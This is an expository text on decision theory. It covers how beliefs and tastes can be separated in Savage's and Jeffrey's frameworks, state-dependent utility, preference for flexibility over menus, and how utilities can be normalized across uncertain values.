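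The theorem covers every preference for early news that satisfies the axioms, so it gives no evidence that a hidden action exists. This is a problem for anyone who wants to move all uncertainty into the outcomes. Ergin and Sarver allow the action to be psychological, such as preparing oneself mentally for the result, and an analyst may be unable to tell that apart from simply liking to know. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026), in *Time Consistency Temporal Resolution and Separation*, distinguish the taste in Kreps and Porteus's model, which they treat as purely psychic, from the planning benefit of learning about income early. An analyst who can identify a concrete action, such as a house purchase or a loan, has a reason to include it in the outcome model. Inventing an action when none can be identified only redescribes the same preference.

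### What an outcome model costs

Building an outcome model can take much more work than choosing a weight. Someone who replaces a weight on reliability has to estimate how often machines break down, what repairs cost and how many customers leave. Each yes-or-no uncertainty can double the number of outcomes. Abbas and Cadenbach admit that their approach requires the analyst to work out how factors such as work speed affect cost, but say this should be an important part of any detailed analysis. They don't estimate how much better the resulting decisions would be.

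The firm may not need much detail about breakdowns. Suppose a breakdown costs between 100 and 1,000. Raising reliability from 0.90 to 0.99 is then worth between 9 and 90 to a risk-neutral firm. If the improvement costs 5, the firm should pay for it, and if it costs 95, it shouldn't. More research into breakdowns would be useful only if the price is between 9 and 90. At a price of 50, for example, the improvement is worthwhile if a breakdown costs more than about 556.

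The firm can also use the model to estimate how much that research is worth. If breakdown costs of 100 and 1,000 are equally likely, the improvement is worth 49.5 on average, so the firm should not pay 50 for it. If the firm could learn the cost first, it would buy the improvement only when a breakdown cost 1,000, and would then gain 40. There is a one-in-two chance of that, so the information is worth up to 20. An engineer can learn much more about the cost from repair bills and sales records than from asking managers how strongly they feel about reliability.

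A detailed outcome model can still be worse than a rough weight if it leaves out something important. Suppose a breakdown costs 100 in repairs and another 300 in lost customers, but the analyst has data only on repairs. With her model, she values the improvement at 9, but its real value is 36. An experienced manager who gave reliability a weight of 350 would value it at 31.5, which is much closer. The analyst can't add his weight to her model, because the weight already includes repairs and she would count them twice. But she can ask him what he thinks a breakdown costs in lost customers. If he says 250, her model also gives 31.5, and she can correct his guess when the sales figures come in.

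## Why choices alone cannot separate beliefs from tastes

An analyst can ask a manager how likely a breakdown is and, separately, what it would cost. Economists have often preferred to infer both from what people choose, because people may answer questions carelessly but bear the consequences of their choices. However, many different pairs of beliefs and tastes lead to exactly the same choices.

### How Savage derives both at once

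*On rereading Savage* (2021) traces Savage's theory to two earlier lines of work. Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defined a person's probabilities by the bets she would accept, in effect taking the value of money as given. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given and derived utilities. Savage set out to derive both probabilities and utilities.

In his theory, a person ranks *acts*, each of which assigns an outcome to every state. The analyst begins with bets. If the person would rather win a prize when it rains than when a fair coin lands heads, she must think rain has more than an even chance. If she would rather bet on at least one head in two tosses than on rain, she must put the chance of rain below three-quarters. Bets on more tosses narrow the range further. Once every event has a probability, each act amounts to a lottery, and the analyst can find utilities by matching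 lotteries as before.

Two of Savage's six axioms connect her preferences in different states. *State neutrality* requires her to rank outcomes the same way in every state. The other, P4, requires that which event she would rather bet on not depend on the size of the prize. Savage proved that if her preferences satisfy all six axioms, exactly one set of probabilities, combined with a utility function over outcomes, represents them. But the probabilities are unique only if the analyst also assumes that each outcome has the same utility in every state, which the axioms don't establish.

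### The same choices from different probabilities

In the machine example, the risk-neutral firm gives strong demand a probability of 0.5. It values machine B, which pays 180 if demand is strong and nothing if it is weak, at 90, so it buys machine A, which pays a certain 100. A second firm gives strong demand a probability of 0.75, but money matters more to it when demand is weak, perhaps because it would then be close to bankruptcy.

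| | First firm | Second firm |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of strong demand | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Probability of weak demand | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Utility of each unit earned if demand is strong | 1 | 0.667 |
| Utility of each unit earned if demand is weak | 1 | 2 |
| Expected utility of machine A | 100 | 100 |
| Expected utility of machine B | 90 | 90 |

The second firm has a *state-dependent utility*, meaning that the utility of an outcome varies with the state in which the firm receives it. The two firms rank these machines, and all other options whose earnings depend on demand, in the same order.

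The general argument takes one line. Let p(s) be the probability of state s and u(s, x) the utility of outcome x in that state. Pick any positive number c(s) for each state and let C be the sum of all the products c(s)p(s). Now define

q(s) = c(s)p(s)/C and w(s, x) = u(s, x)/c(s).

The new probabilities q(s) add up to 1. In each state the c(s) cancels, so the new expected utility of every act is the old one divided by C, and the ranking stays the same. In the table, c is 1.5 for strong demand and 0.5 for weak demand. Other values of c could make the probability of strong demand 0.99 or 0.01 without changing the choices.

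Watching the firms respond to news doesn't help separate their beliefs from their tastes. Suppose both read a forecast that is twice as likely to appear before strong demand as before weak demand. Their probabilities of strong demand rise to 0.667 and 0.857, and both switch to machine B.

The second firm also satisfies Savage's axioms. It always prefers more money to less, and the size of a prize never changes which event it would rather bet on. An analyst who applied Savage's theorem to its choices would wrongly conclude that it believed strong demand had a probability of 0.5.

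### Mr. Smith's bet

The best-known example of this problem comes from *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (Aumann, 1987). Mr. Smith loves his wife, who is about to have a dangerous operation. He may prefer to bet on her survival because money would mean less to him without her.

Suppose he gives her a 40% chance of survival, and $100 is worth 1 to him if she lives and 0.5 if she dies. A bet that pays $100 if she lives is worth 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, and one that pays $100 if she dies is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A $100 bet on a fair coin is equally likely to pay whether she lives or dies, so it is worth 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. He therefore prefers betting on her survival to betting on the coin, and an observer would conclude that he thinks she will probably live. Savage's method would put his probability of her survival at 0.4/0.7, or 57%.

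Savage replied that the difficulty was serious but he was willing to live with it until something better came along. As a partial defence, he suggested describing outcomes more fully. "$100 with his wife alive" and "$100 without her" are then different outcomes, and each may well have the same utility in every state.

This defence has an odd consequence, because Savage's theory requires Mr. Smith to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including an act that gives him "$100 with his wife alive" in the state where the operation kills her. Savage said that he could contemplate the lady dying medically and yet returning to her husband in good health. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a tension within the theory. Someone who likes lemonade only on hot days needs "lemonade in hot weather" as an outcome, but she must then also rank getting lemonade in hot weather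 on a cold day. The more detail outcomes contain, the more acts of this kind she has to rank. Nobody could ever offer them to her, so she couldn't show how she ranks them by choosing.

In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) makes Mr. Smith a surgeon, which gives his wife a reason to want his opinion before she agrees to the operation. Baccelli varies how her death would affect him. In one version it would make him more cautious, so that a sum x is worth x to him if she lives and √x if she dies. He thinks the operation is as likely to succeed as to fail. He can bet either that it fails, or that it succeeds and he also draws the one red ball from a box of five, which has a 10% chance. For a prize of $100 he prefers the 10% bet, which is worth 10 to him, to the bet on failure, which is worth 5. For a prize of $9 he prefers the bet on failure, which is worth 1.5, to the 10% bet, which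 is worth 0.9. Because his choice changes with the prize, it violates P4, so the analyst at least knows that something is wrong.

In another version, Mr. Smith would give up worldly concerns if his wife died and would find money a burden. He would therefore rather win $1 on an impossible event than on her death, which violates state neutrality. But other cases violate none of the axioms. Baccelli also describes a political expert who expects a candidate to win but dreads it so much that no payoff would matter to her if he did. She would never pay anything for a bet on him, so Savage's definitions class his victory as an event she considers impossible, even though she expects it. A person whose utility changes only in scale between states, like the second firm or Mr. Smith in the 40% example, also violates no axiom.

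State-dependent utility isn't irrational. As Baccelli notes, insurance economists routinely assume that the value of money depends on a person's health, and the assumption does no harm when they only want to predict which policies people buy.

### What extra evidence can show

Drèze, who had been working on this problem since the early 1960s, considered people who can influence the event they are betting on, which insurance economists call *moral hazard*. A firm that gets a bonus only if demand is strong will advertise heavily, and a firm that gets one only if demand is weak will not. Some combination of payments leaves the firm indifferent between strong and weak demand, so it gains nothing by influencing demand. Those payments have equal utility in their two states, a comparison that ordinary bets can't supply. The analyst can find these combinations from what the firm would pay to learn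 its bonus before deciding how much to advertise. This evidence consists entirely of choices, but it exists only for events the person can influence, so it wouldn't help with bets on next week's weather.

Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, determine probability and utility without assuming any link between preferences in different states. Their method uses hypothetical comparisons in which the analyst supplies the probabilities. In the 40% example, the analyst might ask Mr. Smith to imagine that his wife's chance of survival is one half. If money is worth half as much to him without her, he should say that $100 if she lives is as good as $200 if she dies. In his real bets, he treats $100 if she lives as equal to about $133 if she dies, because he thinks her death is more likely. The ratio of the two figures, 133/200, gives his odds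 on survival as two to three, which is a probability of 0.4.

Mr. Smith can answer the hypothetical question, but no one can make him choose under odds he doesn't believe. Baccelli argues that any complete solution needs preferences that go beyond choices in this way. That weakens the case for working from preferences, since the analyst could ask Mr. Smith directly how likely his wife is to survive. Economists distrust such answers because people may not act on them. But the analyst can use the hypothetical question to check his answer against his real bets. If he says his wife has a 40% chance of surviving, and that money would be worth half as much to him without her, he should be indifferent between a bet that pays $100 if she survives and one that pays $133 if she dies.

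A theorist can also choose one set of probabilities by convention. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler modify Savage's theory so that utility can depend on events, find that many sets of probabilities then fit the same choices, and give an economic argument for selecting one. Such a convention gives everyone the same probabilities to work with, but it can't show that Mr. Smith believes them.

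### When the preferences have gaps

Beliefs and tastes are even harder to separate when a person's ranking is incomplete. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) uses an example from Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane that could describe the earlier firm whose two directors must agree. One director gives strong demand a probability of 0.1 and a middling prize a utility of 0.1, on a scale from 0 for the worst prize to 1 for the best. The other director's figures are 0.3 and 0.4. Neither director's tastes depend on demand.

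As before, an equal average of the two directors' expected utilities agrees with every preference they share. Multiplying probability by utility, the middling prize under strong demand contributes 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to one director's expected utility and 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 to the other's, an average of 0.065. The average probability of strong demand is 0.2, so the prize's utility in that state is 0.065/0.2 = 0.325. The same calculation for weak demand gives 0.231. The prize's utility therefore depends on demand in the average, although it does not for either director.

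Nau starts from Frank Anscombe and Aumann's version of Savage's theory and removes the completeness axiom. A set of expected utilities, some possibly state-dependent, then represents the preferences. The usual state-neutrality axiom guarantees only that at least one member of the set combines ordinary probabilities with a state-independent utility. The axiom extends known preferences from one state to others, so it has little effect when the person has stated few preferences.

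In one of Nau's examples, the ordinary axioms allow an option's expected utility to be as low as 0.5, but it is at least 0.564 under every state-independent utility that fits the person's answers. Nau proposes a stronger axiom that closes this gap. He also says that even with complete preferences, giving outcomes state-independent utilities is "ultimately arbitrary and untestable".

### Utility as the chance of meeting a target

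Even when nobody disputes the probabilities of the states, an analyst can turn the whole utility function into a belief. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, interpret the expected utility of a lottery as the probability that it does better than another, independent lottery. Suppose a firm wants only to reach a target T, which is uncertain and unrelated to the machine it buys. If u(x) is the probability that T is no higher than x, a machine with random earnings X reaches the target with probability

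P(X ≥ T) = E[u(X)].

This is the expected utility formula, so maximizing the chance of reaching the target is the same as maximizing the expected value of u. Conversely, an analyst can rescale any bounded increasing utility function to run from 0 to 1, and the result is the probability distribution of some target, subject to a technical condition about jumps.

The cautious firm's utility can take the form 1 − exp(−x/100) for earnings of zero or more. This is also the cumulative distribution of an exponentially distributed target with a mean of 100, so the firm's risk tolerance equals its average target. Machine A has a 63.2% chance of reaching the target, and Machine B has a 0.6 × 83.5%, or 50.1%, chance, so the firm buys A. A risk-neutral firm behaves as if its target were equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 180. A then has a 55.6% chance of reaching the target and B has a 60% chance,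 so this firm buys B.

Bordley and LiCalzi extended the equivalence to Savage's theory. An observer who saw only choices among machines could not tell whether the cautious firm disliked risk or had a target it was unsure about. The equivalence doesn't show that the firm has a target, or that a firm with a target would care only about reaching it. A firm that needs 150 to repay a loan may still prefer earning 500 to earning 151.

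Other evidence can separate the two explanations. If a real target exists, the firm should pay to learn it. It could then buy A when the target is at most 100 (a 63.2% chance) and B when the target is between 100 and 180 (a 20.3% chance). This would raise its chance of success from 63.2% to about 75%. A firm that simply dislikes risk has no target to learn about and would pay nothing.

The independence assumption also matters, because Castagnoli and LiCalzi (2006) show that ordinary state-independent expected utility is the case in which the target is independent of the acts. Suppose the firm wants to match a rival that will earn 120 if demand is strong and 50 if it is weak. Earnings of 100 then meet the target only when demand is weak, so the firm's utility for 100 depends on demand.

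LiCalzi argues that the choice of language can still affect how people build models. Someone who thinks about targets may ask whether the target changes with the options on offer, and LiCalzi uses this idea to explain people's choices between Allais's lotteries without assuming that they distort probabilities. Bordley (2018), in *Elicitation in Target-Oriented Utility*, recommends targets for practical work because they are often easy to identify, as with the status quo, and because analysts can estimate their uncertainty from data. That advice suits a firm with a loan to repay, but if the target is only a restatement of the utility curve, there are no data on it to use.

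### Small worlds

How much detail an analyst includes affects the probabilities she infers, as well as which attributes count as direct. Savage illustrated his small worlds with a cook deciding whether to break a sixth egg into a bowl that already holds five good ones. A six-egg omelette is one possible outcome in this small world, but it is still an uncertain prospect in a larger one, because the cook doesn't know whether the guests will enjoy it.

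Ideally, the small model should give the same probabilities as the large one, but Savage found that it need not. Suppose the second firm believes that, in the larger world, strong demand has a probability of 0.75, and that "earning 100" will pay for a new office when demand is strong and prevent bankruptcy when it is weak. An analyst who describes outcomes only by earnings leaves out this difference. Her small model satisfies all of Savage's axioms and predicts every choice of machine, but it gives strong demand a probability of 0.5. Savage called a small world that satisfies his axioms a *pseudo-microcosm*, and one whose probabilities also match the larger world's a *real microcosm*.

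### Values without final outcomes

Richard Jeffrey's theory, published in 1965, avoids the problem of where to stop by doing without final outcomes. Its subject matter is propositions, such as "it rains" or "I take the job". A person has both a probability and a value for each. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the different ways in which p could be true, then

V(p) = V(p₁)P(p₁ | p) + V(p₂)P(p₂ | p) + …,

where P(p₁ | p) is the probability of p₁ given that p is true.

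Suppose someone considering a job thinks she has a 0.7 chance of liking her colleagues, which she values at 0.9, and a 0.3 chance of disliking them, which she values at 0.2. Taking the job is then worth 0.69. The 0.9 may itself be an average. If she likes her colleagues, there may be a 0.8 chance that they stay, worth 0.95, and a 0.2 chance that they leave, worth 0.70. She can keep splitting outcomes this way or stop, and the value of the job is the same as long as her estimates are consistent. The theory doesn't specify where uncertainty ends and pure preference begins.

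In Jeffrey's theory, probabilities are conditional on the act, so a smoker can treat her length of life as depending on whether she quits. Savage's theory requires states to be independent of acts, so she would need to describe the states differently, for example by how her body would respond to smoking. Jeffrey's theory also leaves out propositions the person considers impossible, so no one has to rank having lemonade in hot weather on a day that is cold.

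The drawback is that preferences determine beliefs less exactly. Ethan Bolker proved the main theorem for Jeffrey's theory in the 1960s, and the probabilities in it are not unique. Suppose a proposition that is certain to be true has a value of 0, and every value is comfortably above −1. If we multiply each proposition's probability by one plus its value, and divide its value by the same number, all the averages still hold and the ranking of propositions stays the same. For example, suppose a dry weekend and a wet weekend each have a probability of 0.5, with values of 0.5 and −0.5. After the change, the dry weekend has a probability of 0.75 and a value of 0.33, and the wet weekend has a probability of 0.25 and a value of −1. Someone who thinks the two equally likely therefore has the same preferences as someone who expects a dry weekend and would be more upset by a wet one.

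The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this may be one of the main reasons economists have largely ignored the theory. The philosopher James Joyce sees it as a strength, because he thinks reasonable conditions on someone's preferences shouldn't be enough to determine her beliefs. He would add conditions on which propositions she judges more likely, which again means relying on evidence other than her preferences.

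### Whether utility needs complete worlds

Abram Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, uses Jeffrey's theory to criticise a view he calls "reductive utility". On this view, a rational person's utility function takes a complete physical description of the world and returns a number, which a computer could calculate to any desired precision. Demski objects that nobody thinks in complete descriptions. People care about things like tables, friends and beauty, and they can always add a detail they had not considered.

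His main example is a button that someone can press on any day. The world is worth 10 if she ever presses it and −10 if she never does. No program can calculate this value from a complete history of an endless world, because after any number of days without a press, she might still press it the next day. Jeffrey's theory requires only a probability that she will press it, which she can update. Suppose she first gives "never" a probability of one half and divides the rest among the days, giving each day half the probability of the day before. Her expected value is 0 at the start, about −3.3 after one day without a press and about −7.8 after three. Pressing the button is worth 10, so she can easily decide.

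A reviewer of the post agreed that physical descriptions are the wrong place to define utility, but thought the case for Jeffrey's theory was weak because someone can keep a utility function and define it over the things she cares about. The reviewer also doubted that anyone needs utilities a computer can't calculate, and pointed out that Jeffrey's theory doesn't always avoid the problem. For example, if the button gets pressed only when a randomly chosen computer program eventually stops, a computer can't calculate the probability of a press.

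These replies leave Demski with a narrower claim, and he accepted in discussion that he had shown only that there is a plausible alternative to one particular view. His argument shows that a person can have consistent preferences without first valuing complete outcomes, but not that an analyst who finds outcomes convenient should stop using them.

Readers of the post also gave different accounts of how they make decisions. One reported judging how likely an act's consequences were and, separately, how good they would be. Another reported only picturing what each activity would be like, without then valuing what he pictured. If he stopped wanting to play a video game, he would say that he now expected a duller evening from it, although a friend might say that his tastes had changed.

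### A matter of fact or of convenience

An analyst who only wants to predict or recommend choices among a fixed set of acts can put a factor in either the probabilities or the utilities. Only their product affects the choice, so she can use whichever division is easier to estimate.

The division matters when one part of the model changes and the other doesn't. Suppose a bank promises both firms in the table a cheap loan if demand is weak, so that the second firm no longer fears bankruptcy and money is worth the same to it in either state. The first firm still values machine B at 90 and buys A, but the second now values B at 0.75 × 180 = 135 and buys it. An analyst who had assumed the second firm's probability was 0.5 would have wrongly predicted that it would buy A.

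This test assumes that the loan changed the value of money to the firm and not its beliefs about demand. The choices don't establish this, but it is easy to accept because a loan to one firm gives customers no reason to buy more. The assumption lets the analyst treat the firm's probability as a fact about the firm. Finding that probability is also useful in practice, because she could learn from sales data that 0.75 is too optimistic, but not that the firm is wrong to fear bankruptcy.

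Mrs. Smith can't run a test like this on her husband, because no one can change how much he would value money without her and leave the rest of his life as it is. To learn his opinion of her chances, she will have to ask him.

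## Uncertainty about one's own preferences

Mr. Smith knows what money would mean to him without his wife, but many people are unsure of their own preferences. A model of their choices needs to represent that uncertainty somewhere. Whether it can go into the outcome model depends on what they are unsure about.

Sometimes the uncertainty is only about payoffs. Game theorists often add a random term to a player's utility when they mean that she doesn't know how much she will earn. If she is risk-neutral, a random amount of utility is equivalent to a random amount of money, and the analyst can move the random term into the outcome model without changing any choice.

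A person may also not know how much she will enjoy something. *Utility Quilting* (2013), an anonymous post on the forum LessWrong, describes a diner who must order soup or a bagel before she knows whether her teeth are sore. She would prefer soup if they are sore and the bagel otherwise. An analyst can treat sore teeth as a state of the world and list four outcomes, such as a bagel eaten with sore teeth. The diner will learn the state when she takes her first bite.

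Another player's preferences are even easier to treat as part of the world. To an inspector, a factory owner's willingness to cheat is an unknown fact, like tomorrow's weather.

Uncertainty about preferences is hard to model when someone can't decide what she ought to want. She may know exactly how a burger will taste and how the cow lived, and still be unsure whether eating meat is wrong. Nothing she experiences after eating it will settle the question. An analyst can list "a burger, if eating meat is wrong" as an outcome, but then has to decide how bad it is compared with "a dull salad, if eating meat is harmless".

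### An opponent of unknown type

In the earlier inspection example, the inspector needed to visit 10% of the time if complying had a utility of 0.9 for the factory owner, and 70% of the time if it had a utility of 0.3. If she doesn't know which owner she faces, she has to guess what he wants, he has to guess what she thinks he wants, and so on without end.

The economist John Harsanyi avoided this chain in articles published in 1967 and 1968. He added an opening move that randomly assigns each player a *type*, which covers everything the player knows privately, including his preferences. Each player learns his own type but knows only the probabilities of the others' types. The inspector's uncertainty about the owner's preferences becomes uncertainty about the result of this random move, so the usual methods for finding an equilibrium apply.

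Suppose the owner is equally likely to be timid, with a utility of 0.9 for complying, or bold, with a utility of 0.3. The inspector gains four times as much from catching a cheat as she loses by visiting, so a visit is worthwhile if the chance of cheating is above one in four. If she visits less than 70% of the time, the bold owner always cheats, so the chance of cheating is at least a half and she would do better to visit every time. If she visits more than 70% of the time, nobody cheats and her visits are wasted. In equilibrium she visits exactly 70% of the time. The timid owner complies and the bold one cheats half the time, so the overall chance of cheating is one in four.

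If only one owner in five is bold, the bold owners alone can't raise the chance of cheating above one in five. The inspector then visits just 10% of the time. Bold owners always cheat, and timid owners cheat one time in 16.

Harsanyi's method never averages utilities across types. Each type of owner compares only his own options, so multiplying all the bold owner's utilities by ten would change nothing. If the two types were equally likely, an inspector who averaged their utilities would get 0.6 for complying and wrongly conclude that he should visit 40% of the time. Every bold owner cheats at that rate.

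The standard version does assume that both sides agree on the probabilities of the types, which a real inspector and owner might not.

### Keeping both dishes on the menu

An analyst can treat a person's future tastes in a similar way, as if chance will pick the type she becomes. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, worked out how this uncertainty would show in her choices. He considered someone who first chooses a *menu*, or set of options, and later picks one option from it.

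If a diner knew she would want steak, a restaurant serving steak and salad would be just as good to her as one serving only steak. If she prefers the restaurant with both dishes to one with only steak and to one with only salad, she must think she might want either.

Kreps assumed that a longer menu is never worse. He also assumed that if adding some dishes to a menu makes it no better, adding them to a longer version of that menu makes it no better either. He proved that anyone who ranks menus in this way chooses as if she had a list of possible future tastes, s₁, s₂ and so on, and gave each menu the value

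V = max U(b, s₁) + max U(b, s₂) + …,

where each maximum is the utility of the best dish b on the menu for someone with that taste.

More than one list of tastes can explain the same preferences. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) gives the example of someone who cares only about how many of three dishes are on the menu. The table shows two sets of moods that would each explain this.

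| | Fish | Steak | Pasta |
|---|---|---|---|
| *One favourite*: mood 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| mood 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| mood 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| *Full ranking*: mood 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| mood 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| mood 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Menus of one, two and three dishes are worth 4, 5 and 6 if she has one favourite in each mood, and 3, 5 and 6 if she has a full ranking in each mood. The menus rank in the same order either way, so we can't tell from her choices among them which moods she expects.

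Dekel and colleagues solve this by putting lotteries on the menu. Suppose a menu offers fish, or a coin toss between steak and pasta, and the restaurant adds a coin toss between fish and steak. If she has only one favourite in each mood, she never has a use for the new item, and the menu is worth 5 with or without it. If she has a full ranking in each mood, she would choose the new item in mood 2, and it raises the menu's value from 4.5 to 5. They prove that only one set of future tastes fits her choices among such menus, as long as each taste obeys expected utility theory.

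Some models of menu choice drop the assumption that adding options never makes a menu worse. A dieter may prefer a restaurant that serves only salad to one that also serves steak, because she expects the steak to tempt her. Her choices among menus then show which future tastes she wants to be free to follow and which she wants to restrain.

Gorno and Natenzon show in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility* that a liking for longer menus also fits someone who is extremely pessimistic about her future tastes, so it doesn't prove that a person averages over her possible tastes.

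### Tastes that stand in for events

In 1992 Kreps suggested another reading of his theory. A person may know that something she can't foresee or describe could happen, and still know how she might feel about her options afterwards. Her list of possible tastes then replaces a list of events. Dekel and colleagues give this as their main reason for studying menus. This reading reverses Abbas's advice, because it turns uncertainty about the world into uncertainty about preferences.

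*Contingent preference for flexibility* (Sadowski, 2013) gives the example of a retailer who wants a contract that lets her choose tomorrow how much stock to order. Formally, she is unsure of her future taste for stock, meaning how much profit each quantity would bring her. Sadowski uses "high demand" and "low demand" as convenient labels for the two possible tastes, which are profit functions that nobody else can observe. If demand were public, an analyst could put it in the outcome model.

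*Subjective Contingencies and Limited Bayesian Updating* (Minardi and Savochkin, 2016) keeps the person's tastes fixed and puts all the uncertainty in the outside world. It describes an investor who will pay for an option that is worthless unless a firm's dividend is above $3, so she must think a dividend of $4 is possible. After a report of low mid-year profits, she will pay at most $1 for a share. An analyst who knows the firm sees a contradiction, because profits might be low only because the firm is expanding, which would lead to the $4 dividend. He could conclude that the report made her more averse to risk. Minardi and Savochkin would say that she divides up the possibilities more coarsely than he does and doesn't connect low profits with expansion.

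### How likely is each taste?

Menu choices can reveal which tastes a person expects, but not how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose the diner has a 0.6 chance of wanting steak and a 0.4 chance of wanting salad, and getting the dish she wants is worth 1 more than getting the other. A menu with only steak is worth 0.6, one with only salad is worth 0.4, and one with both is worth 1. Suppose instead that she has a 0.3 chance of wanting steak, and that getting the right dish is worth 2 more when she wants steak and about 0.57 more when she wants salad. Every menu has the same value as before.

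Sadowski notes that this is the same rescaling that underlies the earlier examples of state-dependent utility. It is a bigger problem here because, as Dekel and colleagues point out, the usual way of finding probabilities assumes that tastes are the same in every state. Someone whose future tastes were the same in every state would have no reason to want a longer menu.

Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, add a record of what the person later orders. If a diner chooses steak on 60% of her visits, they give that taste a probability of 0.6, which determines the scale of her utilities. They require her menu choices and her later orders to match in two ways. If adding a dish improves a menu, she must sometimes order it. If she sometimes orders a dish, and not just to break a tie, adding it must have improved the menu. A diner who pays extra for a menu with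 salad but never orders salad violates the first condition, and one who orders fish after placing no value on having it available violates the second.

A diner could pass both tests and still misjudge how often she will want each dish. Suppose she expects to want steak 30% of the time but wants it 60% of the time. Ahn and Sarver's method would assign her a belief of 0.6 that she will want steak and adjust her utilities to fit her menu choices. The method checks only whether she foresees the right set of possible tastes, and assumes that she knows how likely each one is.

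Sadowski uses public news instead. Suppose consumer confidence is equally likely to be high or low, and the retailer thinks high demand has a probability of 0.8 if confidence is high and 0.4 if it is low. If a contract term is useful to her only when demand is high, having it when confidence is high is worth twice as much to her as having it when confidence is low. She must therefore think high demand is twice as likely when confidence is high. Similarly, a term that is useful only when demand is low is worth a third as much to her when confidence is high, so she must think low demand is a third as likely then. The only probabilities of high demand that fit both ratios are 0.8 and 0.4.

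The method works because the value of each term cancels out when she compares the same demand level under high and low confidence. This requires that confidence be informative about demand and that the value of an order at a given demand level not depend on confidence. Sadowski shows that the second assumption doesn't restrict choices among contracts, so her choices among them can't test it.

### Averaging over candidate utility functions

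Someone who is choosing between a burger and a salad, and is unsure whether eating meat is wrong, has two candidate utility functions. Suppose she gives a 0.7 chance to the view that eating meat is harmless, which favours the burger by 1 unit of utility, and a 0.3 chance to the view that it is wrong, which favours the salad by k units. She should compare 0.7 with 0.3k, and choose the salad if k is above about 2.33.

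Neither view determines k, because multiplying one view's utilities by ten leaves that view's preferences unchanged but changes k tenfold. Adding a constant to one view's utilities is harmless as long as her choice doesn't affect which view is true.

The diner with the uncertain teeth also needs a k. *Utility Quilting* supposes that having the bagel instead of soup when her teeth are fine matters a fifth as much as having soup instead of the bagel when they are sore. With a 70% chance that her teeth are fine, the bagel gets 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and the soup gets 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, so she should order soup. She can judge whether a fifth is about right because she remembers both conditions, whereas nobody has experienced both a world where eating meat is wrong and one where it is harmless.

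The person deciding about meat might therefore be unsure of the scale too. *Utility Quilting* treats this as a minor complication and recommends using the average value of k. That can give contradictory answers. Call the harmless view A and the other view B, and let each view's *stake* be the advantage of the dish it favours. Suppose the views are equally likely, and B's stake is equally likely to be twice A's or half of it. If she fixes A's stake at 1, B's stake is 2 or 0.5, averaging 1.25, so she should have the salad. If she fixes B's stake at 1, A's stake is 0.5 or 2, again averaging 1.25, so she should have the burger.

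| | Stakes of A and B if B's is twice A's | Stakes of A and B if B's is half A's | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's stake fixed at 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 |
| B's stake fixed at 1 | 0.5 and 1 | 2 and 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Total fixed at 3 | 1 and 2 | 2 and 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Fixing a stake at 1 adds an assumption, even though it looks like only a choice of unit. When she fixes A's stake, she assumes that the burger matters just as much on view A whichever ratio is correct, so more is at stake overall under the ratio that gives B the larger stake. This doesn't follow from the ratios alone. To take an average, she also has to know how much is at stake in one case compared with the other.

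She could use the geometric mean, which is √(2 × 0.5) = 1 whichever stake she fixes, but the axioms give no reason to use it because it isn't an expected value. It could also make her ignore view B altogether, since even a 1% chance that B's stake was 0 would make the geometric mean 0.

### Setting the scale by a rule

One response is *normalization*, which uses a fixed rule to put every candidate utility function on a common scale. For example, the rule may rescale each function to range from 0 to 1 over the available options, or to have the same variance as the others.

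A common range can make the result depend on options that nobody wants. Suppose she now thinks there is a 0.6 chance that eating meat is wrong. If the menu has only a burger and a salad, the better dish on each view scores 1 and the other 0, so the salad gets 0.6 and the burger 0.4. The restaurant then adds veal. On the view that eating meat is wrong, veal is much worse than beef, so the salad scores 1, the burger 0.9 and the veal 0. On the view that eating meat is harmless, the burger scores 1, the veal 0.5 and the salad 0. The salad still gets 0.6, but the burger gets 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94. Adding veal has changed her order from salad to burger, even though veal comes last. Wolfert's rescaling of design scores had the same fault.

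The rule can also override her opinion about how the stakes compare. With two dishes, it makes her indifferent exactly when the two views are equally likely. But if she would give up meat at a 10% chance that eating it was wrong, she already thinks the stakes are unequal. Normalization is easier to defend for someone with no such opinion, though she still has to choose between a common range and a common variance.

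### Expected expected utility

Boutilier (2003) examines the general form of the calculation in *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*. An analyst calculates each option's expected utility under every candidate utility function, then averages the results, weighting each by that candidate's probability.

Boutilier warns that the recommendation depends on exactly how the analyst writes the utility functions, and uses the axioms of decision theory to look for conditions under which the average makes sense. To see the difficulty in the machine example, suppose the firm choosing between machine A's certain 100 and machine B's 0.6 chance of 180 has a 0.75 chance of being risk-neutral and a 0.25 chance of having the cautious firm's preferences.

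| Scale used for both candidates | Average for A | Average for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earning 0 has utility 0, earning 180 has utility 1 | 0.606 | 0.600 | A |
| Earning 0 has utility 0, earning 100 has utility 1 | 1 | 1.008 | B |

Both scales represent each candidate's preferences correctly. The upper row assumes that going from 0 to 180 matters equally to the firm under either candidate, and the lower row assumes the same about going from 0 to 100. Expected expected utility can't determine which assumption is right, because it requires a common scale as an input.

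Once a scale is set, the calculation gives the same ranking as a single utility function, the average of the candidates, so the firm can ignore its uncertainty when making one purchase. The uncertainty matters if the firm can learn more about its preferences before it buys. On the upper row's scale, learning which candidate was right would raise its expected utility from 0.606 to 0.639, because it would then buy B if it was risk-neutral and A if it was cautious.

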